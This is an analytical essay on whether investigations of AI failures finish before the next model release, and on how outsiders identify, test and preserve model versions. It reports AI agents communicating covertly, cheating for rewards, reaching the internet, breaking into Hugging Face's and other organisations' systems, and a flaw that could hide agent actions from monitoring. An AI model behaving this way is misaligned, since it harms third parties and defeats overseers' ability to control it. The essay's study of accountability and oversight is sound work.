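A developer can confirm that a failure has stopped without knowing why it happened. Critics of rapid replacement expect any explanation to come too late for the next model. Comparing how long investigations take with how often new models come out would test this prediction.

### A simple ratio

Investigation time is the time from a failure to a published account of its cause. Dividing it by the average interval between releases gives the number of successors that a developer would be expected to release before the cause is known:

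successors before the explanation = investigation time / release interval

OpenAI's main releases since GPT-5 have been 67 days apart on average, according to the dates in its log and TecAdmin's date for the latest one. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, and the company published its explanation on 26 August. That was 44 days after the attack ended, or about 0.7 of the average time between releases.

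If releases were evenly spaced and failures were equally likely at any point in the cycle, a 44-day investigation would have about a two in three chance of overlapping with a new release. In this case, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 two days before the attack and GPT-6 Astra eight days after the explanation, so no release fell during the investigation. If the attack had come a month later and the investigation had taken just as long, Astra would have come out before the explanation.

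Academic research is much slower. In the 25 journal articles that Iacono examined, the newest model was a median of 395 days old at publication, which gives a ratio of about 6. The formula applies only loosely here, because the 395 days are counted from a model's release rather than from a failure, and an article can document a failure without looking for its cause. In medicine the delay has grown. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* reports that the newest model family in a study was on average about 4 months old in early 2023 and 18 months old in the second quarter of 2026, long enough for about eight releases at OpenAI's pace.

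### What the ratio leaves out

Whether a cause is found before the next release depends heavily on when one starts counting. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's agents had been misusing its internal systems for two months before they reached Hugging Face. Agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for one another in a shared service for software packages, and some used it to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May.

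| Start of the clock | Days to the explanation on 26 August | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| First message between agents, 12 May | 106 | 1.6 |
| First internal sighting, about 26 May | 92 | 1.4 |
| End of the attack on Hugging Face, 13 July | 44 | 0.7 |
| OpenAI's security alert, 19 July | 38 | 0.6 |

Whichever of the two May dates is used, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 before it explained the problem. A version of GPT-5.6 with reduced safeguards took part in the attack.

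What counts as a release also matters. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) found that eight leading developers took an average of about 3.4 months to improve on their own previous result on the same benchmark. With that interval, the ratio for the Hugging Face attack falls to 0.4. The software around a model changes far more often than the model does. According to *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), OpenAI releases 12.4 new versions of its coding agent, Codex, per week, so a 44-day investigation would span nearly 80 versions. Release counts leave out silent updates and cases like one in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), in which Xiaomi replaced the model behind an API name without changing the name.

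The ratio also ignores the time a developer needs to act on an explanation. If the developer finishes each model's main training 30 days before release, it needs the explanation 30 days earlier to use it, and the ratio for a 44-day investigation rises to (44 + 30)/67, or 1.1. OpenAI's staff knew their findings before publishing them, and the company said it was already building many of the resulting improvements into its next generation of models. But very little of Astra's training can have taken place in the eight days between the explanation and the release.

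Finally, the ratio treats every published account as an explanation, however little it explains, and leaves out failures that nobody ever explains.

### Five incidents

The table lists five incidents from 2025 and 2026. The last column gives the developer's first main release after the failure began.

| Incident | Failure | Discovery by the developer | Published account | Next main release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
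| Antisemitic posts by xAI's Grok | 7–8 July 2025 | 8 July | 12 July | Grok 4, 9 July |
| Faults in the systems that run Claude | From 5 August 2025 | Late August | 17 September | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September |
| Access to an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | – | – | GPT-5.6, 9 July |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 19–20 July | 26 August | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September |
| Internet access by an OpenAI research model | About 20 September 2026 | About 20 September | 23 October | GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November |

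In three of the five cases, the account came before the next main release. The exceptions are the Medicare case, which has no date for an explanation, and Grok. xAI published its account in less than a week, the shortest time in the table, but had already launched a new model by then.

xAI's account, which it posted on X, blamed a change to the instructions that Grok received when it replied to other users. Engineers tested the instructions and identified lines that had led Grok to copy the tone of extremist posts. xAI removed the faulty code and said that the underlying language model was not the cause. If that is right, the launch of Grok 4 could neither have fixed the fault nor destroyed the evidence. The account did not settle why nobody had caught the change before it went live.

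The old failure then resurfaced unexpectedly in the new model. When some users asked Grok 4 for its surname, which it didn't have, it searched the web, found coverage of the earlier incident and answered "Hitler". xAI had already explained the first failure, but correcting the instructions could not remove the news stories about it.

Users had complained for weeks that Claude's answers were getting worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three separate faults in the software and hardware that run its models. A workaround had been hiding one of them. Engineers added it in December 2024 after noticing that the system occasionally dropped the most likely next word. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had dealt with the root cause, and this exposed the deeper fault.

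In those eight months Anthropic released several new models, all of which could have run on the same faulty software. A patch had worked around the fault for so long that engineers thought the fault itself had been fixed. Anthropic said it was slow to notice the problem because its tests did not pick up the decline that users reported, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. It published this account 12 days before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5.

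In the Medicare case, most of the delay came before the Australian government knew about the incident. The access took place on 18 June 2026, and the government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra between those dates. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company has been reviewing its models' past activity since July and has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. An organisation cannot ask what caused an incident it does not know about, and by the time it learns of the incident it may have lost the logs needed to find the cause.

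### What OpenAI explained in August

The Hugging Face attack is the best documented of the five, and it shows how little can be inferred from a report's date about the state of an investigation. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool detected unusual activity on the company's research network on 27 June. Responders traced it to agents that were taking a test of hacking ability and using the shared service as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

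A week later the agents' activity caused the service to fail. OpenAI took it offline, withdrew the agents' credentials, blocked the weakness they had used and rebuilt the service. It resumed the tests on 7 July. By the next day the agents had found another way to leave messages and another way to reach the internet, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI had patched the problem without understanding it. The leaders who managed the response did not know how extensively the agents were communicating, although other staff had seen signs of it in May and June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The interval that mattered was the two days or so between the repair and the restart of the tests, not the time between model releases, and it was far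 too short for anyone to find out why the agents had behaved as they did.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and by 29 July had published a technical post-mortem showing what the agents had done on its servers. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the post-mortem, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face could not say what in OpenAI's training had produced the behaviour, because only OpenAI had the relevant records.

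In its own explanation four weeks later, OpenAI named four contributing patterns: the models cheated to earn rewards, kept working on tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission, and took on goals from one another. The evidence is strongest for the tasks that seemed impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board.

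To explain the cheating, OpenAI searched records of training that had helped produce the main model involved. It found that attempts to get round a task's rules had become more common as training went on, and that training had sometimes rewarded them. OpenAI wrote that this "may have contributed" to the later cheating. To show that it did, the company would have to train a comparable model without those rewards and see whether it cheated less.

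In a test designed after the incident, OpenAI gave models the standing instructions and surrounding software that its customers use, protections it had left out of the July tests. The models' tendency to attack outside systems fell more than 100-fold. This is good evidence that the attack was preventable, but it does not show why a model without the protections would attack. OpenAI was also still reviewing why it had responded so slowly to the early signs.

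Two members of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out a separate inquiry. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which came out on the same day as OpenAI's report. METR has since called for independent investigations with a wider scope. According to The Decoder, METR wants them to establish, among other things, whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's countermeasures would reliably deal with the root causes. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI now puts out a main release about every nine and a half weeks on average, so an investigation that takes longer than that will on average span more than one.

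### Whether developers stop to find out

A developer that needs more time can stop work, and OpenAI did so twice in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI intended to release. The company had already halted all work with the main model behind the attack on 25 July. Anthropic also paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks that summer.

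When OpenAI published its explanation on 26 August, some research was slowly resuming, but its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company restarted that run two days later, according to its *Path to Astra*. So in August, outsiders could at least read about the causes before the most important work resumed.

In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI published its account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October, 22 days after training resumed.

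Before it resumed, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. It also had a good reason not to publish at once, because some of the flaws were in software that other companies use and attackers could have exploited them. But the account is mainly about containment, and a developer can close the gap through which a model reached the internet without finding out why the model looked for one.

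Outsiders have not been able to confirm all the repairs. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products, but METR and Redwood said they had not verified this.

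The pauses had little visible effect on how often OpenAI released models. GPT-6 Astra came out 56 days after GPT-5.6, a shorter gap than average, despite the August pause. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol during the September pause. The gap before GPT-6.2 Astra was longer than average, at 75 days, but OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra during that time. The intervals might have been shorter without the pauses, and OpenAI says its response to the July attack significantly delayed its research. A pause in training gives investigators more time before the next training run, but not necessarily before the next release, since a company may have other models ready.

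### Whether AI can shorten investigations

AI can already do some of the work of an investigation much faster than people can. OpenAI used automated monitors to search records of millions of task attempts for signs of the behaviour behind the July attack. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Nobody had started to investigate those incidents before the search, so it made an explanation possible as well as quicker.

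The METR and Redwood investigators used AI too. In a post on X that The Code has archived, one of them wrote that they had no strong reason to believe the AIs helping them would try to sabotage the inquiry. He thought they understood the agents' reasoning on some important topics fairly well overall, but expected such incidents to become harder to understand. If future models that help with investigations have faults like the ones being investigated, people will have to check those models' work too, which will use up some of the time saved by using AI.

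In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its automated researchers, AI agents that design and run their own experiments, had mitigated all ten failures assigned to them. This suggests that AI could make repairs much faster. It is weaker evidence that AI can find causes, because an agent can try many remedies until one works without learning what caused the failure.

The same agents could help find causes if developers asked them to. In the clinic example, an agent could train many small models, each with one part of the data altered, and see which ones misread weights. Engineers could then test its explanation by asking it to predict failures that nobody had seen yet. If the agent had found the deleted commas, it would predict that the assistant also misreads 7,5 kg, which an engineer could check in a minute. It would have no reason to predict this if it had only found a good filter.

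Other parts of an investigation may not get much faster. People still have to decide whether to delay a release, a large model takes time to retrain, and an outside organisation has to arrange access before it can begin. Suppose that half of a 44-day investigation consists of reading records and that AI does this ten times faster. The total falls to about 24 days, and the ratio from 0.7 to 0.4. But if AI also helps the developer release models twice as often, the ratio goes back up to 0.7.

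### If releases become more frequent

The intervals between OpenAI's main releases have not clearly shortened since GPT-5, so the following scenario is hypothetical. Suppose an investigation now takes 44 days and the release interval is 67 days, and that each year the investigation time falls by a quarter while the interval halves. The ratio of investigation time to release interval would be about 1.0 after one year, 1.5 after two and 2.2 after three. At that point, a developer would typically have released two more models before it could explain a failure.

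Investigations would also start to overlap. If each release brings one failure that needs investigating, the ratio equals the average number of investigations in progress at once. A developer with a ratio of 0.7 can manage with one team most of the time, but at 2.2 it needs at least three to avoid falling behind. Investigation is the kind of work that companies in Repenning's model give up when they are short of staff. Investigators would also have to keep old models and their surrounding software working for longer, while the company had more new models to run.

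Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish how long each new generation of models took to build, from the start of training until it was ready for release, and how long an independent team with full access needed to complete a review of it. An independent body would define beforehand what counts as a complete review. They are particularly concerned about "review debt", which builds up when a developer starts on the next model before it has properly assessed the problems and uncertainties of the last one.

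Their measure has an advantage over the ratio because a planned review takes place even if nobody has reported a failure. It also has weaknesses, some of which they acknowledge. A company could start the first clock late, and whoever sets the review's scope could make it so narrow that the review is easy to finish. A review's length doesn't establish its quality, so they treat the comparison as a warning sign and do not set a safe level. They put more weight on a rule, published in advance, about what a developer must complete before taking the next step.

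Such a rule need not slow every release, and slower releases also have risks. During its September tests, OpenAI found a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Brotli's developers had removed the root cause from the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem. They did not release a new version at the time, so users remained exposed for months.

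A developer could instead apply the rule only to serious failures, and to whichever step would next expose people to the same danger. In July 2026 that step was restarting the hacking tests. Responders had known since 27 June that agents were using a shared service to communicate. If OpenAI had required an explanation of that behaviour before restarting the tests on 7 July, it might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

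## Whether the version that failed can be identified and examined

Explaining a failure after the next release is still useful if investigators can go back to the version that failed. They need to know which version it was and have a working copy. The developer usually meets both conditions, but a hospital, regulator or academic has to rely on what the developer publishes and which models it still offers.

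### What a model name identifies

In their study of silent updates, Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that offer their own models through an API, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. They answered 29 questions about what each company discloses, using public documents and ordinary API access. The table gives the results that matter most for tracing a failure.

| What the provider offers | Providers out of nine |
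|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 |
| Numerical results from safety tests | 7 |
| A documented name that always refers to the same snapshot | 5 |
| A list showing which snapshot each alias currently points to | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 |
| A way for outsiders to verify that the served model is the one evaluated | 0 |

The zero in the last row means that outsiders cannot verify that a provider serves the same model it tested. It is not evidence that any provider serves a different one. Some APIs return a dated model name with each answer, but the provider supplies that name, and a customer cannot check whether the weights, system prompt and filters match those in the evaluation.

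Anthropic is the only provider that names the snapshot it evaluated. It states in its document for Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran the tests on the final released version. Abraham and Bucknall gave it only partial credit because some of its figures for dangerous abilities are the highest results from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards.

OpenAI's GPT-5 System Card is a more typical case. It gives detailed safety results for two models, gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking, but API customers request a snapshot named gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card does not identify the snapshot that produced the results. A reader might reasonably guess that OpenAI tested the snapshot it released on the same day as the card, but that guess is less safe if a failure occurs months later, after changes to the prompts or filters around the model.

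DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months, so a report that gives the name without a date could refer to any of the ten.

Tracing a failure in a chatbot is harder. Seven of the nine providers also run a chatbot, and none disclosed which dated snapshot its chatbot was using at a given time. OpenAI's log of changes to its chat-latest alias helps somewhat, but a person who reports bad advice from a chatbot can usually give only the product's name and the date.

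One person assigned all the scores. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported them, but did not score the providers independently, so it is unclear how often two raters would have disagreed. The zeros are probably the most reliable results, because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples. The scores describe providers' practices around May 2026, which may have changed since.

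Researchers have developed cryptographic proofs that an answer came from a particular model. These would solve the verification problem, but they are still too slow for everyday use. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such proof takes several minutes to generate for a model with 13 billion weights. It also describes a method that takes much less computation but still needs the provider's cooperation.

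### How outsiders detect a change

Without that cooperation, outsiders can look for a change in the model's answers. They send the same prompts several times on each of two dates, because a model's answers vary even when the model hasn't changed. They test whether both sets of answers could have come from the same distribution, meaning that each possible answer had the same probability on both dates.

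Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare answers token by token. A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which a language model produces text. For any two answers to the same prompt, they count the positions at which both have the same token. They then calculate:

D = W₁ + W₂ − 2B

W₁ is the average number of matches between two answers from the first date, W₂ is the same for the second date, and B is the average number of matches between an answer from the first date and one from the second. If the model has not changed, answers from different dates should match about as well as answers from the same date, so D should be close to zero. A large D suggests a change. D estimates what statisticians call the maximum mean discrepancy.

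Suppose a tester asks the clinic's assistant for the same patient's dose four times on each of two dates. The answers here are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Request | First date | Second date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give 350 mg | Give 350 milligrams |
| 2 | Give 350 mg | Give 350 milligrams |
| 3 | Give 350 mg | Use 350 milligrams |
| 4 | Use 350 mg | Use 350 milligrams |

Of the six pairs of answers from the first date, three match in all three words and three match in two, so W₁ is 2.5. By the same method, W₂ is 2.33. The 16 pairs that combine the two dates have 24 matches in total, so B is 1.5. D is therefore 2.5 + 2.33 − 3, or about 1.83.

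To judge whether 1.83 is large, the tester pools all eight answers and calculates D for each of the 70 ways to split them into two groups of four. Only the original split and the same split with the groups swapped give a D as high as 1.83. If the dates made no difference, a result this extreme would occur 2 times in 70, or about 3% of the time. This is below the usual 5% threshold, so the tester would conclude that something had changed.

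The assistant recommended 350 mg on both dates, so the change made no difference to the patient. The test can detect that answers differ, but the tester has to read them to find out whether the difference matters.

### How often the test is wrong

In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues altered models in known ways and measured how often the test detected the change. They used 25 prompts and collected an average of ten answers to each prompt from each version. Across quantized and watermarked versions, the median detection rate was 77.4%, but the rate varied widely between models. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text.)

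| Model | Watermark detected | 4-bit quantization detected | 8-bit quantization detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 97% | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% | 4% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% | 6% |

The false alarm rate is the share of tests of an unchanged model that report a change. Gao and colleagues set it at 5%, and the measured rates were close to that. For Gemma-2 9B, the test flagged 8-bit quantization no more often than it flagged an unchanged model, so a negative result would have been no evidence that the provider had not changed the model.

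The test was better at detecting when one model had replaced another. In a harder version of the task, which compared characters instead of tokens, it always detected a switch between models from different families, but caught switches between some closely related Llama models only about three-quarters of the time. That is a significant weakness for tracing failures, since a successor usually comes from the same family as the model it replaces.

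Repeated testing makes false alarms a problem. Someone who tests an unchanged model every day at the 5% level should expect about 18 false alarms a year. They can reduce these by repeating the test after each alarm or by setting a stricter threshold, but with a stricter threshold they will also miss more real changes.

The test also needs answers from before the change. If a hospital learns in June that an assistant gave a wrong dose in March, it cannot collect new answers from March. Its logs may help, but they contain only what staff happened to ask, and staff seldom ask the same question ten times. For a closed model, someone must have started collecting answers before anyone knew there would be a failure.

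Open weights remove this difficulty, because anyone can generate fresh answers from the published model. Gao and colleagues used Meta's published weights to check 31 services through which nine companies offered Llama models in summer 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per check. They concluded that 11 of the services produced different answers from Meta's weights. Some differed about as much as another model would.

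### Changes to models in use

Chauvin and colleagues developed a cheaper and more sensitive test and used it to monitor commercial models for more than four months in 2025. Some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the answer. A small change to a model can shift these probabilities without changing the most likely token, so they give much more information than the answer alone.

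The test by Chauvin and colleagues sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and compares the average probabilities (on a logarithmic scale) from two periods. In the laboratory, it could detect a single step of further training. They estimated that hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year at the price of GPT-4.1, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues. But only 23% of the working services they tried on OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, returned the probabilities the test needs.

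Hourly checks of 189 services from ten providers found 37 suspected changes, or roughly one per service every 14 months. To avoid false alarms, a shift counted only if it was far outside the service's normal variation. Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 were real, or how many smaller changes this strict rule missed.

None of the suspected changes affected OpenAI's 19 services. This is good evidence that OpenAI's API snapshots were fairly stable during those months. It is weak evidence about ChatGPT, which the study did not cover.

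By contrast, 34 of the 37 suspected changes affected models with open weights. Publishing the weights preserves one version of the model, but a company that sells access to it can still run it differently. A customer who reports a failure in an open model therefore needs to name both the model and the company that was running it.

The same applies to closed models that more than one company sells. Abraham and Bucknall point out that Microsoft's Azure service adds content filters to OpenAI's models by default, whereas OpenAI's own API does not. A harmful answer that a customer received through OpenAI might not recur on Azure, even if both companies were running the same snapshot.

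### Why detecting a change does not reveal its cause

Many different changes can have the same effect on a model's answers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) lists quantization, further training, added instructions and complete replacement of the model as possible causes of a positive result in its test. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) likewise aims to detect a change whatever its cause. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software.

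This is partly deliberate, since any change that affects answers can break a customer's product or make an experiment impossible to repeat. But an investigator needs to know what changed. If the clinic's assistant stopped giving ten-fold overdoses on 1 June, a test might confirm that its answers changed that day, but it would not show whether the developer had removed the cause or only added a filter.

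Outsiders see only an AI system's final answer, so they cannot reliably attribute it to the model itself. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) call this the "credit assignment problem".

Outside testers can sometimes narrow down why a chatbot's answers changed. If the same company's API still gives the old answers, the cause is more likely the chatbot's instructions or filters than the model's weights. In the clinic, a tester could enter a range of body weights and find that the assistant now rejects everything above 300 kg, which would point to a filter. But confirming either explanation would require the provider's records.

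Providers may not share details of changes to their models. Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about suspected changes in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, although Nebius AI added that it made changes regularly. The companies may have had good commercial or security reasons, but outsiders knew only the date of each suspected change and had no explanation for it.

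A test can also miss a real change. A filter that rejects weights above 300 kg would not affect the reply to "x", or the replies to most requests to continue a paragraph from Wikipedia, which Gao and colleagues used in their main experiments. Both tests could miss the filter even though it changed the behaviour that mattered most to the clinic. Changes to the model's parameters are easier to detect. When Gao and colleagues trained a model further on computer code, its answers to the Wikipedia prompts also shifted, and the test detected this more than half the time.

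A dishonest provider could also try to evade the tests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* considers a provider that sends only some requests to a substitute model. It recommends test prompts that look like ordinary use, so that the provider cannot recognise them and treat them differently. An hourly request containing only the letter "x" would be easy to recognise.

Contracts can also discourage outside testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that the terms of six of the nine providers either explicitly restricted benchmarking or had broader rules against competing use that might cover it. They cite press reports that benchmarking was among the concerns when Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025. Academics are in a different position from competitors, but they may still not want to rely on a favourable reading of the terms.

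### After the model is retired

Testing the current model is enough to show whether it has a fault, but finding out why an older model failed often requires running the older one. Providers withdraw models while studies of them are still fairly new. In the biomedical papers that Wolfrath and colleagues searched, 42% of model mentions were of models that providers had retired by publication or were due to retire within two years.

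Closed commercial models made up 78% of the mentions and open-weight models only 12%. For models with a retirement date, that date fell on average about 18 months after publication. That may be enough time to repeat a simple test, but it is short for a research group that has to read the paper, find funding and design a follow-up.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was no longer available through its provider's API when 57 of the 172 papers that used it appeared, and the same was true for 43 of the 101 papers on Gemini 1.5 Pro. A reviewer or reader who found a surprising failure in one of those papers could not check it by sending the same prompt to the same model.

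Wolfrath and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract model names from abstracts. Human reviewers checked 50 of the extractions and found it 96% accurate, with most of the errors being names it had missed. The full papers may identify the versions more precisely. The 42% figure could rise, because the team counted GPT-4o, the second most common model, as having no retirement date in the API.

The figures also leave out papers that identified a model only as "ChatGPT" or "Claude". These names don't show which model the researchers used, so keeping every old model available would not help. Wolfrath and colleagues want journals to require the full name of the snapshot, much as they expect clinical studies to report the batch number of a drug.

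Another platform may still offer a model that its developer has retired. Abraham and Bucknall report that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon listed it for another 143 days. An investigator who missed the April date could have used Amazon's version, but would have had to consider whether any difference in its answers came from Amazon's system.

### A failure that nobody can now explain

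*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) describes what happens when a model becomes unavailable partway through a study. Sarkar tested whether language models describe the structure of the same prompt the same way each time. The models were open, but Sarkar ran them through a commercial service.

DeepSeek-V3.1 failed on all 27 recorded attempts. An earlier version of Sarkar's study concluded that DeepSeek's models were inaccessible for structural reasons. Sarkar later found a more likely explanation in his own software, which timed out after 60 seconds and recorded any slower answer as a connection failure. Many models that reason before answering take longer than that.

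Running DeepSeek-V3.1 again with a longer time limit would have tested whether the limit caused the failure, but the service had already removed the model. Sarkar withdrew the original claim but could not confirm the new explanation, so the cause remains unknown. If the time limit was responsible, the original claim blamed DeepSeek for a fault in the tester's software.

Sarkar took his measurements between 30 May and 11 June 2026. When he checked on 17 August, the service had withdrawn ten of the 15 models named in the study, including four of the eight in the main results. This evidence comes from a single-author preprint about one service, so it does not show how common such losses are.

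Sarkar had saved 293 of the models' original outputs, which made it possible to redo several of the analyses and find mistakes in them. Although saved outputs can't replace a new experiment, such as one to test whether DeepSeek-V3.1 would have succeeded with more time, they remain available after a model is gone and can show exactly what it did.

Some of what people learned from a model remains valid after the model is lost. Michaelov and colleagues accept evidence from closed models for what they call an existence proof. A reliable record of an assistant giving a ten-fold overdose still shows that such an assistant can make that mistake. Without the model, though, the record is much less useful for finding out how often the mistake occurred, which inputs triggered it, or why.

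### Ways to keep an old version usable

Companies and researchers can preserve old models in several ways, which differ in who can run the model afterwards and whether the prompts, filters and tools around it are also kept.

| Remedy | Who can run the model | What happens to the prompts, filters and tools |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic preserves the weights | Anthropic, and anyone it chooses to let in | The commitment does not mention them |
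| Anthropic continues to offer Claude Opus 3 | People to whom Anthropic gives access | Anthropic controls its own and can change them |
| The developer publishes the weights | Anyone with a copy and enough computing power | They survive only if someone saves them separately |
| Replicate keeps versions with permanent identifiers | Replicate's customers, while it hosts the version | Customers have to save their own |

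Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least the company's lifetime. It also covers future models that see significant internal use, which matters because some of the most serious failures of 2026 involved unreleased models. Anthropic describes this as a small, low-cost step that lets it make old models available again.

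Anthropic could use the weights to reproduce an old failure years later, but it has not promised to let a regulator or an injured customer do so. The commitment covers only the weights, so an investigator who ran them without the original prompts, filters and tools might fail to reproduce a failure and wrongly conclude that the report of it was mistaken.

Anthropic also plans to write a report on each model when the model is deprecated, including an analysis of how it was used and an interview with it. The analysis could help later investigators by recording what the company knew at the time. The interview is weaker evidence of why a failure happened, because a model's explanation of its own behaviour may be wrong.

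Anthropic has gone further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but still offers access to. This is more useful to outsiders than stored weights because they can put new questions to the model. But Anthropic decides who can use it and for how long, and the company is unlikely to do the same for every old model soon because of the cost of serving them. OpenAI's dedicated capacity is an option only for customers who can pay for it.

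Open weights give outsiders the most independence, because anyone who has downloaded a copy can keep running the same version whatever the developer decides later. Researchers can also examine the model's internal calculations, which they cannot do through an ordinary API. Michaelov and colleagues still advise researchers to keep their own copy and record their hardware and software, because a download can disappear and the same weights can behave differently on another system.

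DeepSeek-V3.1 has 671 billion weights, far too many for an ordinary computer, so a hospital may have the legal right to run such a model but be unable to. Published weights also do not necessarily come with the training data. In the clinic example, an engineer with only the weights could establish that the model misreads decimal commas, but would need the data, or the software that prepared it, to discover that someone had deleted the commas.

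Replicate, a company that runs models for customers, offers the best form of identification that Abraham and Bucknall found. It labels each version with a content hash, a short code calculated from the version's contents, so any change to the contents produces a different code. Customers can request an old version by its code, so a tester who recorded the code when a model failed can later request exactly the same files.

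A customer who only sends requests cannot calculate the code independently, so they still have to trust Replicate to run the version it names. Replicate also does not disclose whether it has quantized a model. A matching code would therefore show that a version is the same one the customer used before, but not that it is the same as the developer's original. Even so, Replicate's system shows that a company can give working models permanent identifiers and keep old versions available, at least on its own service.

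Michaelov and colleagues argue that providers of closed models could solve much of the problem by letting users specify an exact version, keeping it available for a reasonable period and credibly assuring them that it has not changed. To their knowledge, no provider does all of this. Permanent public access would be expensive, but a provider could keep old models in storage and run one only when an investigator had a good reason to examine it. The provider would also have to store the system prompt, filter settings and tools in use on each date.

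People who discover a failure can preserve some of the evidence themselves by saving the full input and output, the date, the settings, and the model name that the API returned. On the same day, they can also repeat the request several times and collect ten answers to each of 25 ordinary prompts. This would cost very little, and if the provider later said the model had not changed, they could run the same prompts again and compare the answers.

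## Whether lessons from one model hold for the next

If an investigation explains why a model failed, the explanation may still be useful after the model is gone, depending on what it is about. Developers usually replace the weights in a new model but keep much of the training method, tests, surrounding software and working practices.

### How goblins spread from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. The habit was mostly harmless, but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) follows it through several versions in unusual detail.

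In November 2025 users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word "goblin" in the check that followed. They found that its use in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the model's launch, but the increase did not seem alarming at the time.

GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more often. This time OpenAI noticed that a personality setting called "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. On average, Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did. OpenAI then examined the reward it had used in training to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, this reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to other answers to the same problem.

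OpenAI had applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, but during training mentions of goblins rose almost as fast in answers without that personality. The company also uses its models' answers as training examples, so answers that mentioned goblins could teach the habit again. In March 2026 it retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. When employees tried GPT-5.5 in the coding agent Codex, they noticed the goblins immediately, and the company added an instruction to suppress them.

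The episode contains lessons of five kinds, and a successor inherits them differently.

| What the lesson is about | Lesson from the goblins | What carries over to a successor |
|---|---|---|
| One set of weights | How often GPT-5.4 mentions goblins | Nothing; someone has to measure the new model |
| The training method | A reward for a playful style can spread a habit to other styles | Any reward or data the developer reuses, with its faults |
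| The test suite | The existing tests did not reveal the habit | The same gap, until someone adds a test |
| The surrounding software | GPT-5.5 in Codex needs an instruction to avoid goblins | The instruction, if someone copies it |
| The organisation's procedures | A colleague's odd observation can be worth checking | Whatever staff continue to do |

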